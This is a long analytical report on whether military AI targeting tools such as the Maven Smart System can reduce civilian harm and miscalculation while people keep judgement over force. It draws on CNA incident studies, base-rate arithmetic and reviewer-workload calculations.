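# Whether military AI can reduce miscalculation and civilian deaths while people keep judgement over force

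## The argument, the objection and the terms they use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) largely to handle information. Programs sort drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages, mark possible military targets, and suggest ways to attack them. The best-known American effort, Project Maven, began in 2017, when US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In 2026 American officers used software from that project to choose targets in Iran. Both sides in Ukraine also use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

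Analysts disagree about how military AI affects civilians and whether it makes a war by mistake more or less likely. Some think software could catch what hurried people miss, such as a family walking into the blast area or a false warning of a missile launch. They want armed forces to speed up those uses and hold back the ones that only make force faster or more frequent. This report calls that policy selective acceleration. Critics answer that speed itself erodes the deliberation that restraint depends on.

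A case without any AI shows what the critics want to protect. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the American F-16 pilot Houston Cantwell recalls escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from four directions in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but no vehicles were exploding and he feared for the people in nearby houses, so he and his wingman held off. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Tactical patience means using the time available to verify before attacking. Human judgement over force goes slightly further and means that a person makes an informed decision whether to attack, with the time, the evidence and the authority to refuse, all of which Cantwell had.

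### The targeting cycle

Armies break an attack into a sequence of steps, the targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain. The US Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Suppose a rocket launcher is parked near a farm. Analysts find it in drone, satellite or other surveillance, fix it by establishing its exact coordinates and confirming its status, and track it if it moves. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, defines these opening steps this way. The next step is confusingly named "target". A person or program makes a nomination, a proposal to approve the launcher as a target. Staff choose a weapon and estimate what the blast would do to the farmhouse, often with a lawyer's advice, and a commander approves or refuses. A crew then engages (attacks) the launcher. Finally, analysts assess what and whom the weapon hit.

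The sequence can take minutes for a moving vehicle and weeks for a building. During the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria, planners told David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, that approving a single target could take more than 45 days, because for some targets the rules required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Later steps don't correct an early error unless somebody rechecks the earlier work. If analysts have mistaken a farmer's truck for the launcher, choosing the weapon well and estimating the blast carefully will not protect the farmer.

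### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The term "military AI" covers too many different systems to argue about as one. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey the systems that armed forces use or may soon use, from logistics software to drone swarms, and argue that a sound criticism of one often doesn't hold for another. The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons matters most for the question of who decides to use force.

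A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information, or recommends actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes an equivalent definition from the US Defense Department and gives the Bullfrog as an example. The US Marine Corps selected this system in July 2026. It automatically detects drones, tracks them and aims a gun at them, but it meets the definition only if it also fires without a person's order.

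American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires all such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes this standard as flexible.

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir, is the most important decision-support system in American use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the system from public demonstrations, company documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. These can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted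 signals and written documents. Before Maven, officers collected this information from separate terminals, sometimes on paper.

The software combines its information on one map. Computer-vision programs, which recognise objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. When a user picks a target, the system proposes aircraft or other weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, lets users ask questions in plain English and can search thousands of detections for patterns.

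People are involved at two points. Analysts confirm or reject the labels that the programs assign, and a person orders the strike from the same screen. Ordering the strike can amount to little more than approving a target. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir's representatives told the defence publisher Janes that parts of the process can run automatically until a human operator approves a target and the software links the sensor to the weapon. In such a system, only that approval separates decision support from an autonomous weapon.

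CSIS credits the system with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, and says it can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The figures in the explainer measure speed, output and staffing, but not mistakes.

### Civilian harm, miscalculation and the law

Civilian harm means the death or injury of civilians and damage to their homes, schools, hospitals and other property. It happens in two main ways. In a misidentification, the attacker mistakes civilians or a civilian object for a military target and hits them. Collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack on a real military target. A more accurate bomb can reduce collateral damage, but it doesn't protect people the attacker has mistaken for the enemy.

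Miscalculation is a wider term that covers any decision to use or threaten force based on a false belief about an event, or about an adversary's intentions or strength. A government that mistakes an exercise for the start of an invasion, and fires first, has miscalculated. The risk of such mistakes depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good detector will be false.

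International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who plans or orders an attack:

- **Distinction:** direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule permits some civilian deaths, including foreseen ones.
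- **Precautions in attack:** take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

Diplomats have asked for years whether AI weapons could comply with the principle of distinction. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) argue that the duty to take precautions has received far less attention, even though software could help most there. Which precautions are feasible also depends on the tools available. If a search for nearby schools takes seconds, a commander can hardly claim there was no time for it.

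### Three premises and the replies to them

Laid out in full, the hopeful argument needs three premises:

1. Some military uses of AI reduce error.
2. Armed forces can separate those uses from uses that merely speed up attack.
3. A person can still decide whether to use force.

**Reducing error.** Lewis and Ilachinski, who work at CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military, are the main source for the claim that software can prevent mistakes. They base this claim on several thousand incidents of civilian harm, and they suggest four functions to start with. A program could raise an alert when people enter the target area. It could compare new images with those used for the original damage estimate and detect changes, such as an extra car beside a building. It could warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one analysts had been following. It could also recognise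 a red cross or red crescent that the crew had missed. All four functions only raise an alarm, so a false alarm usually just causes some delay.

One existing product of this kind, Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using a global list of protected sites and any data the customer adds. The customer sets the radius and the number of checks. The list can be out of date, which Air & Space Forces Magazine gives as a reason for adding newer sources.

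The objection is that the programs are too unreliable to play any part in targeting decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit critical of the industry, made this case in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026). She said Maven's accuracy was as low as 50 percent on average and 30 percent in some conditions, and compared it to flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair, because a program that must find and identify a truck in a satellite image has far more than two possible answers. Her 30 percent figure also came from an investigation that was already two years old. Her better example is an Air Force targeting model that its users believed was 90 percent accurate but was only 25 percent accurate in practice. Good test results may not hold when the terrain or enemy changes, whether a program is looking for civilians or tanks.

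American officials have tended to present speed and accuracy as a single benefit. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that AI could make commanders' decisions both faster and better, in remarks quoted by War Room, the Army War College's online journal. Selective acceleration requires separating the two. Critics reply that the same software serves both purposes and that armed forces will use the time saved to carry out more strikes. Khlaaf calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" in a statement on the AI Now Institute's site.

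A 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, gives this reply some weight. Drawing on Manson's book, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two friends of a man named Barakat, who lost an arm. He said that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The detection resembled the first alert on Lewis and Ilachinski's list, because the software had found somebody near the target whom people had overlooked. It could serve as a warning or as a target nomination, depending on what the commander took the vehicle to be.

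Lewis and Ilachinski do not assume that armed forces will choose to use AI to protect civilians. They saw no military seeking equipment because it could spare civilians, and they call what remains "a matter of will".

**Keeping the decision.** Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the Iran war that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Deptula told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the line that matters is between AI that supports the targeting cycle and AI that controls it. Critics object that a person may approve a machine's recommendation without really deciding. Khlaaf, in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, calls the division between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or fail to act because it gave no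 warning. Rejecting a machine's advice when it is right is called algorithm aversion. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, worries that judgement becomes procedural as recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Witnesses raised a similar concern with Congress in September 2026, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

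Others accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* that the moment of attack is the worst time to rely on human judgement. His example is a white van that may or may not carry explosives. Any rule for attacking such vans must balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants commanders and designers to set that balance beforehand, when they have time to think, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes a more moderate position, in which designers, commanders and operators all exercise judgement and the operator can still stop an attack.

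Cantwell's decision is a problem for Santoro's argument because the rules settled beforehand allowed the bombing, but the pilot saw that it was unnecessary. Santoro could answer that a better rule would have made bombing depend on whether the enemy fire was doing any damage, and that other pilots under the same rules might have dropped the bombs. Newer systems that run on language models and pursue goals over many steps raise a further difficulty. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* argues that a designer's intentions cannot sufficiently explain what such a system does in a particular battle.

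### Fewer errors than what?

Even if all three premises hold to some degree, civilian deaths may not fall. The civilian harm rate is the share of strikes that harm civilians, so the number of harmful strikes can rise while the rate falls. In an invented example, an air force carries out 100 strikes a month and 10 of them harm civilians, a rate of 10 percent. New software halves the rate to 5 percent but saves so much staff time that the air force now carries out 400 strikes a month. Twenty of those harm civilians, twice as many as before. The law does little to limit this total because commanders judge proportionality strike by strike, a gap noted in Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

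The total may also mislead if the extra strikes shorten the war or replace heavier bombing. Deptula recalls that restrictive rules once stopped American forces from attacking the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died because they let him go. A fair comparison has to allow for those deaths, even though nobody can count them.

Even comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't is hard. A US military spokesperson told *The Independent* and Airwars, which records civilian casualties, that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still secret, so the rise could have other causes. Anyone who claims that AI reduces error therefore has to say whether they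 are comparing its use with the same strikes planned by people alone, a slower campaign or no attack at all, and whether they mean fewer errors per strike or fewer in total.

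## How civilians are attacked by mistake, and which mistakes software could catch

Much of the public evidence on how militaries attack civilians by mistake comes from CNA, where Lewis and Ilachinski work. Its analysts have studied about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen in which military operations harmed civilians.

CNA's work began with friendly fire. During the Iraq war that started in 2003, a pilot matched information about an enemy to the wrong location, attacked it, and hit both friendly troops and civilians. CNA's analysts reconstructed the attack from investigation reports, data from combat systems and press accounts, and found causes nobody had understood before. They then applied the same method to civilian deaths.

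### The ways a strike goes wrong

Misidentification takes two forms. In a misperception, soldiers see a civilian's appearance or behaviour as threatening. In a misassociation, they have correct information about a real enemy but attach it to the wrong person, vehicle or place.

In one near miss caused by misperception, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that military convoys often used and thought they might be burying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. In other cases, soldiers at checkpoints shone green lasers at approaching drivers to warn them to stop, but some drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired on them.

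Collateral damage has more varied causes. Sometimes planners foresee civilian deaths and accept them, but in most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, planners did not foresee them. They either missed people who were there or misjudged what the weapon would do. A family may be inside the building all along, move in after planners estimate the damage, or walk into view seconds before the attack. The weapon may miss, also wreck the house next door, or set off explosives stored at the target.

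A 2023 follow-up, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, divides these causes into 12 pathways and says AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. This is CNA's judgement, which it did not test in trials.

In Afghanistan, about half of the civilian harm incidents were misidentifications. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, by Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), 2025), puts the share at nearly half for American and coalition operations from 2007 to 2010. Lewis also co-wrote the study behind the first figure, so the second is not an independent check. The true share may well be higher, because an attacker who mistakes a farmer for a fighter will probably record a dead fighter, and the case is counted as a civilian harm incident only if somebody disputes the record.

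### Why the first remedies failed in Afghanistan

Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but incidents kept rising. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near real targets, so their remedies did little to protect people whom crews mistook for the enemy.

The forces began keeping systematic records in late 2008, at first to rebut outside accusations. In 2009 CNA's analysts searched the records for patterns, and commanders changed their orders on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell, where the analysts could measure it, so fewer operations cannot fully explain the decline. However, the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison, and it comes from the organisation that helped design the changes.

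AI played no part in this improvement. A 2009 order told leaders to limit strikes on residential compounds. Crews took more care over compounds but kept bombing gatherings of people in the open until a later order covered those too. Analysts also found that crews who attacked in self-defence sometimes kept attacking after the danger had passed. After a few warning shots hurt civilians, the forces stopped firing them. Total harm then rose, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn a driver.

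Morais Figueiredo and Lewis describe a similar case in Ukraine, where the armed forces set up a group in 2018 to track civilian casualties. The group found that certain mortars caused a disproportionate number of them, partly because mortar fire needed approval from a less senior commander than other artillery fire did. The army then required more senior commanders to approve mortar fire.

Software can fail in the same way as the early Afghan remedies if its designers have the wrong cause in mind.

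### Five functions and where they break

Lewis and Ilachinski looked for tasks narrow enough for AI to perform. They ruled out using AI to find another way to achieve a mission, such as posting snipers in advance instead of calling in aircraft, because they considered the problem too open-ended. They made this judgement in early 2022, before today's language models. The remaining tasks included their four alerts and a better record of civilian life.

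One of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations was people walking or driving into the target area at the last moment. Software could monitor live video and warn the crew when a new person or vehicle appears inside a boundary drawn around the target. Crews need this help because they often zoom in just before firing, which narrows their view. Software that receives only the zoomed video has the same problem, so it needs a wider view or a second camera. Even then, it will miss people under a roof or a tree. A warning after launch is useful only if the crew still has time to steer the weapon somewhere safer.

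A second program would compare the images that planners used for their damage estimate with the latest ones, which may be days or weeks newer, and mark the differences. It would not catch an estimate that was wrong from the start. If a family was already sheltering indoors when the first image was taken, the program would find no change and give no warning. Such errors are a real risk because the estimates rest on a standard statistical model, and war disrupts where people live and sleep. Lewis and Ilachinski mention confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting. They also note that armed forces do not correct these models against the results of actual strikes, though doing so would not require AI.

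The check for a swapped vehicle would compare the vehicle on the screen with the history of the track, including earlier images and any intercepted signals, and warn when they no longer match. It would have the most trouble when it is most needed, after the vehicle disappears behind a building in a city full of similar cars. If analysts chose the wrong car at the beginning, the check would not catch the mistake, because it only tests whether the car is still the same one. Comparing images also would not help when a pilot and a controller on the ground are talking about two different places. To catch that mistake, software would have to compare the locations each of them has in mind.

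Recognising a red cross or red crescent is the most straightforward of the tasks. The program alerts the operator or a superior if it finds a protective symbol in an image. But many battlefield sensors work in infrared, and CNA points out that coloured symbols are hard to see in it. Symbols also fade and tear, and many places full of civilians have none. An enemy may misuse a symbol, or the site may have lost its legal protection, so the alert only ensures that somebody considers whether the site is protected.

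The last proposal is a record of civilian daily life. Military analysts already study a suspect's "pattern of life", meaning where the person goes and whom they meet. They count visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence of a threat, but Lewis and Ilachinski found no process for counting visits to clinics or aid offices as evidence against one. CNA blames this one-sided approach for the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Software could combine video, written reports, maps and information from aid organisations to list reasons to doubt that a person is an enemy.

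Such a record is only as accurate as the reports that go into it. Aid organisations have had to use different notification systems in different wars, with incompatible formats and slow processing. In 2023 USAID, then the American government's aid agency, was leading work on a shared system that would let organisations update their own locations and armed forces import them directly. Even accurate data may go out of date within days when people flee.

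The five functions cover some of the main kinds of mistake better than others. Two of them, the alert for new arrivals and the comparison of images, look for unseen people near a target but do not check the choice of target. According to Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, misperception causes more of the misidentifications in air strikes than confusion over location does. The main proposal for reducing misperception, the record of daily life, is also the hardest of the five to build. A program can often detect a person, but the facts that determine whether that person is a fighter may not be visible in any image.

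### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone struck a car driven by an aid worker, killing ten civilians, including children. The military announced that it had stopped a suicide bomber who threatened the airport. Lewis and Ilachinski asked whether AI could have helped. In their account, which is provisional because the military was still investigating when they wrote it, the Americans made two errors. They mistook the driver for a bomber because of how he looked and behaved, and they failed to allow for the family in the courtyard where the missile struck.

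An alert for new arrivals might have drawn attention to the family, if the camera could see them, but it would not have changed anyone's mind about the driver. A commander who believed that a bomb was about to reach a crowded airport might still have struck and judged the deaths proportionate. Lewis and Ilachinski therefore suggest combining the alert with an automatic pause to give people time to review the whole case.

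Comparing old and new images would probably have helped little, because planners prepare a damage estimate for a building they have studied in advance, and this target was a car moving around a city. The check for a swapped vehicle would not have helped either if the Americans had followed the same car throughout. Symbol recognition could have helped only if an emblem was visible on the car or at one of its stops.

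The record of civilian daily life looks most useful here. Before the strike, the car had reportedly stopped at the premises of the driver's organisation, which was registered with USAID, so one part of the American government knew of the organisation while another was treating its employee as a bomber. Software that checked the car's route against a list of aid offices could have given the analysts an innocent explanation for the stop. They might still have dismissed that explanation, since a bomber could also visit an aid office.

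*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the Americans carried out the strike without Maven. One member of the Maven team made a stronger claim, writing that the ten civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This goes well beyond the evidence. Better object recognition might have revealed the people in the courtyard, but it would have labelled the car as a car and the driver as a person, which the Americans already knew.

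### How often an alert would be right

Even a good warning program can raise more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes, and 50 of them have civilians nearby whom nobody has seen. If the program raises an alert for 90 percent of those 50 strikes and 10 percent of the other 950, it raises 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones.

The program catches 45 of the 50 dangerous strikes and misses 5. It also causes 95 needless pauses, so about a third of its 140 alerts are true. The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the table shows for the same program in places with fewer or more unseen civilians.

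| Strikes with unseen civilians, out of 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Needless pauses | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8 percent |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32 percent |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69 percent |

By these numbers alone, the middle row looks like a very good trade-off. If each needless pause lasts five minutes, the air force loses about eight hours over 1,000 strikes and has the chance to stop 45 of them from harming civilians. A delay matters more when troops are under fire or a target is about to escape, so a crew may then have good reason not to wait.

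Crews see alerts one at a time, and two out of three are false alarms. If crews come to dismiss a third of all alerts without looking, they will miss 15 of the 45 true warnings, and 20 strikes will go ahead with civilians nearby instead of 5. That is still far fewer than the 50 that would go ahead without alerts. An alert can therefore be worth having even if people only half trust it, but the whole benefit is lost if they switch it off.

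Troops have disconnected military AI before, though the tool was not a civilian alert. When the Maven team took its first algorithms to Somalia, special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them, according to Kraus. A contractor later helped the troops get some value from the software, although more than half of its detections were still wrong. Kraus does not say that false detections were why the troops disconnected it. Even so, troops under pressure may reject a tool even if it would help on average.

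Designers can reduce false alerts by setting the program to respond only to stronger evidence. Suppose the stricter setting catches 70 percent of the dangerous strikes and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest. Then 35 of 54 alerts are true, almost two thirds, and crews will probably take them more seriously. But the program misses 15 dangerous strikes instead of 5. Choosing a setting means deciding how much delay to accept for each strike on unseen civilians that an alert might prevent. A commander should make that choice openly and not leave it to a supplier's default. A simpler improvement would be to show the crew the image that set off the alert, so they can check it in seconds.

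Trusting the software too much is also dangerous. In the original example, 860 strikes produce no alert, but 5 of them still have unseen civilians nearby. The figure of 50 also assumes that crews keep looking as carefully as before. If they look less carefully because the software is running, they will miss people they would once have noticed, and the software will miss some of those people too.

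### Measured accuracy

The invented program is much better than some real ones. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Khlaaf's figure of 30 percent probably comes from the same data, in which Maven's rate dropped below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

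These numbers are a strong argument against replacing the analysts, but a weaker one against giving them a second check. Suppose the percentages measure the share of objects found, and people and software miss objects independently of each other. The analysts would miss 16 percent of objects and the software would miss 40 percent of those, leaving about 6 percent that neither finds. The real gain would be smaller, because fog and tree cover hamper both. But a program that is worse than people overall can still notice something they overlook. Kraus recounts that during one early raid, a Maven algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

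Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because they often come without a definition. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after the first combat trials began in 2017. That seems to contradict the account of early detections that were mostly wrong. The difference could come from different tests or from how accuracy was calculated. The program in the invented example gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 strikes, so its maker could truthfully call it 90 percent accurate even though two thirds of its alerts are false. A buyer would need to know both the share of civilians that the program misses and the share of its alerts that are false.

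A model can perform much worse on new terrain than its average success rate suggests. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, Manson's book reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines. People had stood out against the dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan, but in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. The algorithms also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

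Developers can repair some of these failures quickly. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how American forces supporting Ukraine in 2022 gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The software then began to find tanks. But training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. Armies routinely photograph enemy tanks, but to train a civilian alert, somebody would have to decide to collect and label pictures of families, farm vehicles and aid convoys in each new place before the strikes begin.

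Camouflage mainly affects the search for enemies. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. Most civilians don't camouflage themselves, which should make them easier to detect, but those who shelter from bombing in cellars and under trees are as hard to see as hidden soldiers.

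A program's estimate of its own reliability may not help crews tell good alerts from bad ones. The Air Force model that Khlaaf cited gave a confidence estimate of 90 percent, Military Times reports. Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

Newer figures are scarce. CSIS says the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on board the drones she investigated had not been successful, partly because the software was difficult to fit to many kinds of aircraft. In June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that makes recommendations to teams attacking targets at short notice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its stated aims were to reduce the mental load on those teams and speed up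 parts of the targeting cycle. None of these figures or trials measures how often a program detects civilians the crew has missed, which is the figure most needed to support the case for the alerts.

### What armed forces have, and what they have asked for

Some of the necessary parts are in use, such as Maven's labelling of objects in video. The US Air Force also uses Palantir's Targeting Workbench, an application with optional AI tools. At a demonstration in June 2025, Palantir's engineers showed Air & Space Forces Magazine how it can flag civilians passing through an area. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection, and the results can then feed into the company's Collateral Concern Check. This is close to the alert for new arrivals. But the account comes largely from Palantir and includes no test results, and the demonstration is not evidence that Air Force units use the feature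 in combat.

The Australian armed forces tested symbol recognition in field experiments and found it useful, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, who give no error rates. More than three years later, Morais Figueiredo and Lewis still list it among the opportunities that states should explore, along with alerts for possible misidentification and the merging of data on civilians.

Lewis and Ilachinski found no military demand for such tools in 2022. They noted that armed forces had bought even precision weapons to hit targets more effectively. Later that year Lloyd Austin, then US Secretary of Defense, signed a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to spread good practice. The plan provided staff and official backing for this work. But in 2025 Morais Figueiredo and Lewis found that armed forces often still had to adapt tools made for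 other purposes. They also found that existing methods concentrated on civilians near a target and overlooked civilians whom attackers mistake for targets.

Demand for these tools may also depend on the kind of war. Deptula welcomes tools that check for civilians, but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would not use them against a Chinese invasion force heading for Taiwan. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day there, and thinks the most important ones would be far from civilians. That may be true of a fleet at sea or a buried command post, but not of ports, railways and bases beside towns. The American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 landed less than 100 yards from a naval installation.

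The support that began in 2022 has since shrunk. By early 2026 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, had cut the centre's workforce by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. People doing this kind of work discovered that half of the mistakes in Afghanistan were misidentifications. Without such staff, a force that installed all the proposed alerts would struggle to tell whether they were preventing any deaths.

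## Where the saved time goes: more checking or more strikes

Civilian alerts are a small part of what armed forces want from AI. Most targeting software speeds up finding targets and preparing attacks. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says AI's main contribution to the targeting cycle is to shorten each stage. According to Drone Wars' *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, the British Army's Project ASGARD uses AI to connect sensors with artillery and other weapons, and aims to make the army "ten times more lethal".

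A force that saves an hour of analysis can use it for verification, such as having a second analyst review the evidence or keeping a drone over a building longer. It can also raise its tempo, the number of attacks it makes in a given time. Or it can cut staff and leave verification and tempo unchanged. Commanders make this choice, and selective acceleration depends on them choosing verification often enough, which critics doubt they will do.

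### Three numbers that determine the harm

The total harm from a series of strikes is the product of three numbers:

**civilians harmed = number of strikes × chance that a strike harms civilians × average number harmed when it does**

The second number is the civilian harm rate. The equation is true by definition, whatever causes the harm, but it is useful for seeing how little some claims establish. The claim that software makes strikes more accurate is about the second number, and perhaps the third, but not the first.

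Suppose an air force carries out 300 strikes a month and 4 percent of them, or 12, harm civilians. New software halves that rate to 2 percent, and the staff use the time it saves to triple the number of strikes to 900. Now 18 strikes a month harm civilians. If each harmful strike harms three people, the number of people harmed each month rises from 36 to 54, even though the average strike is safer.

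The break-even condition follows directly. Total harm falls only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the harm per strike shrinks. With N for the number of strikes, p for the chance of harm and m for the average number harmed, and with 1 and 2 marking the periods before and after the software arrives, the condition is:

N₂ / N₁ < (p₁ × m₁) / (p₂ × m₂)

If m stays the same, halving the chance lets the air force double its strikes to 600 without causing more harm than before. To triple them without extra harm, it would have to cut the chance to 1.33 percent.

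The third number, how many people each harmful strike harms, is easy to forget. If the air force starts hitting people in their homes and this number rises from three to six, the same 18 harmful strikes harm 108 people instead of 54.

In practice the three numbers affect each other. Commanders tend to attack the clearest and most valuable targets first, so extra strikes will often fall on targets with weaker evidence, and the chance of harm may rise with the number of strikes. Verification lowers both the number of strikes and their average danger, because a reviewer who finds a family in a building removes a dangerous strike from the list.

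### The reviewer's arithmetic

According to CSIS, the more than 1,000 strikes on Iran on the first day were ten times what had been possible before the Maven Smart System. If a headquarters received 1,000 target nominations in a day and had one review desk, staffed around the clock, the reviewers would have an average of about 86 seconds for each nomination, working without a break.

Reviewing 1,000 nominations a day for 20 minutes each takes 20,000 minutes of work. A post staffed round the clock supplies 1,440 minutes a day, so the headquarters needs 14 of them. The number of posts needed rises quickly if reviews take longer and falls if nominations arrive more slowly. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, told Responsible Statecraft that American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, an average of 325 a day.

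| Time for each nomination | Posts needed for 1,000 a day | Posts needed for 325 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 28 |
| 5 hours | 209 | 68 |

If it takes five people to keep one post occupied through shifts, leave and illness, 14 posts require 70 reviewers. That is a small number for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day, so a military that allows only 86 seconds to review each target has either chosen that limit or failed to plan. It may still struggle to find 70 people who know the language and area well enough to notice a mistake.

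Adding reviewers also doesn't give more time to the commander who approves their work. If one person must approve all 1,000 attacks, that person still has 86 seconds for each, however carefully others have prepared the files. The force can delegate approval to more commanders, but then more junior people will make some of the decisions.

The daily total overstates the rush in one respect, because staff can examine a fixed site such as a radar station or a bunker weeks before a war. Some of the first day's targets therefore probably had far more than a few minutes of review. But the information from an early check gets older, so somebody has to look again before the attack. The missile that hit the school in Minab struck in the opening days of the campaign, when the pace was highest.

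### What the 18th Airborne Corps did with the time

The best-documented time saving comes from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, developed its version of the Maven Smart System. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and software developers practised the whole targeting cycle together, first in simulations and later by firing live rounds at practice targets.

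With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. The corps therefore needed about a hundredth of the staff, but the comparison does not show that its attacks came a hundred times faster. Exercises on a firing range also cannot show what happens to civilians.

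Such a saving could free people to do a great deal of checking. If an army kept all 2,000 people and moved the 1,980 it no longer needed into verification, in three shifts, each of 1,000 daily nominations would get almost 16 hours of somebody's attention. No army would do this, and many of the original 2,000 were presumably not analysts, but even a tenth of that labour would allow an hour and a half for each nomination.

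Army leaders instead hoped that units using the system could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Vision of Humanity converts this into one decision every 3.6 seconds. That pace would be absurd for one person, but 20 people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision. Spending 20 minutes on each decision would require 334 people working at once. The goal of 1,000 an hour therefore allows careful review only if hundreds of people share the work or most of the checking has happened earlier.

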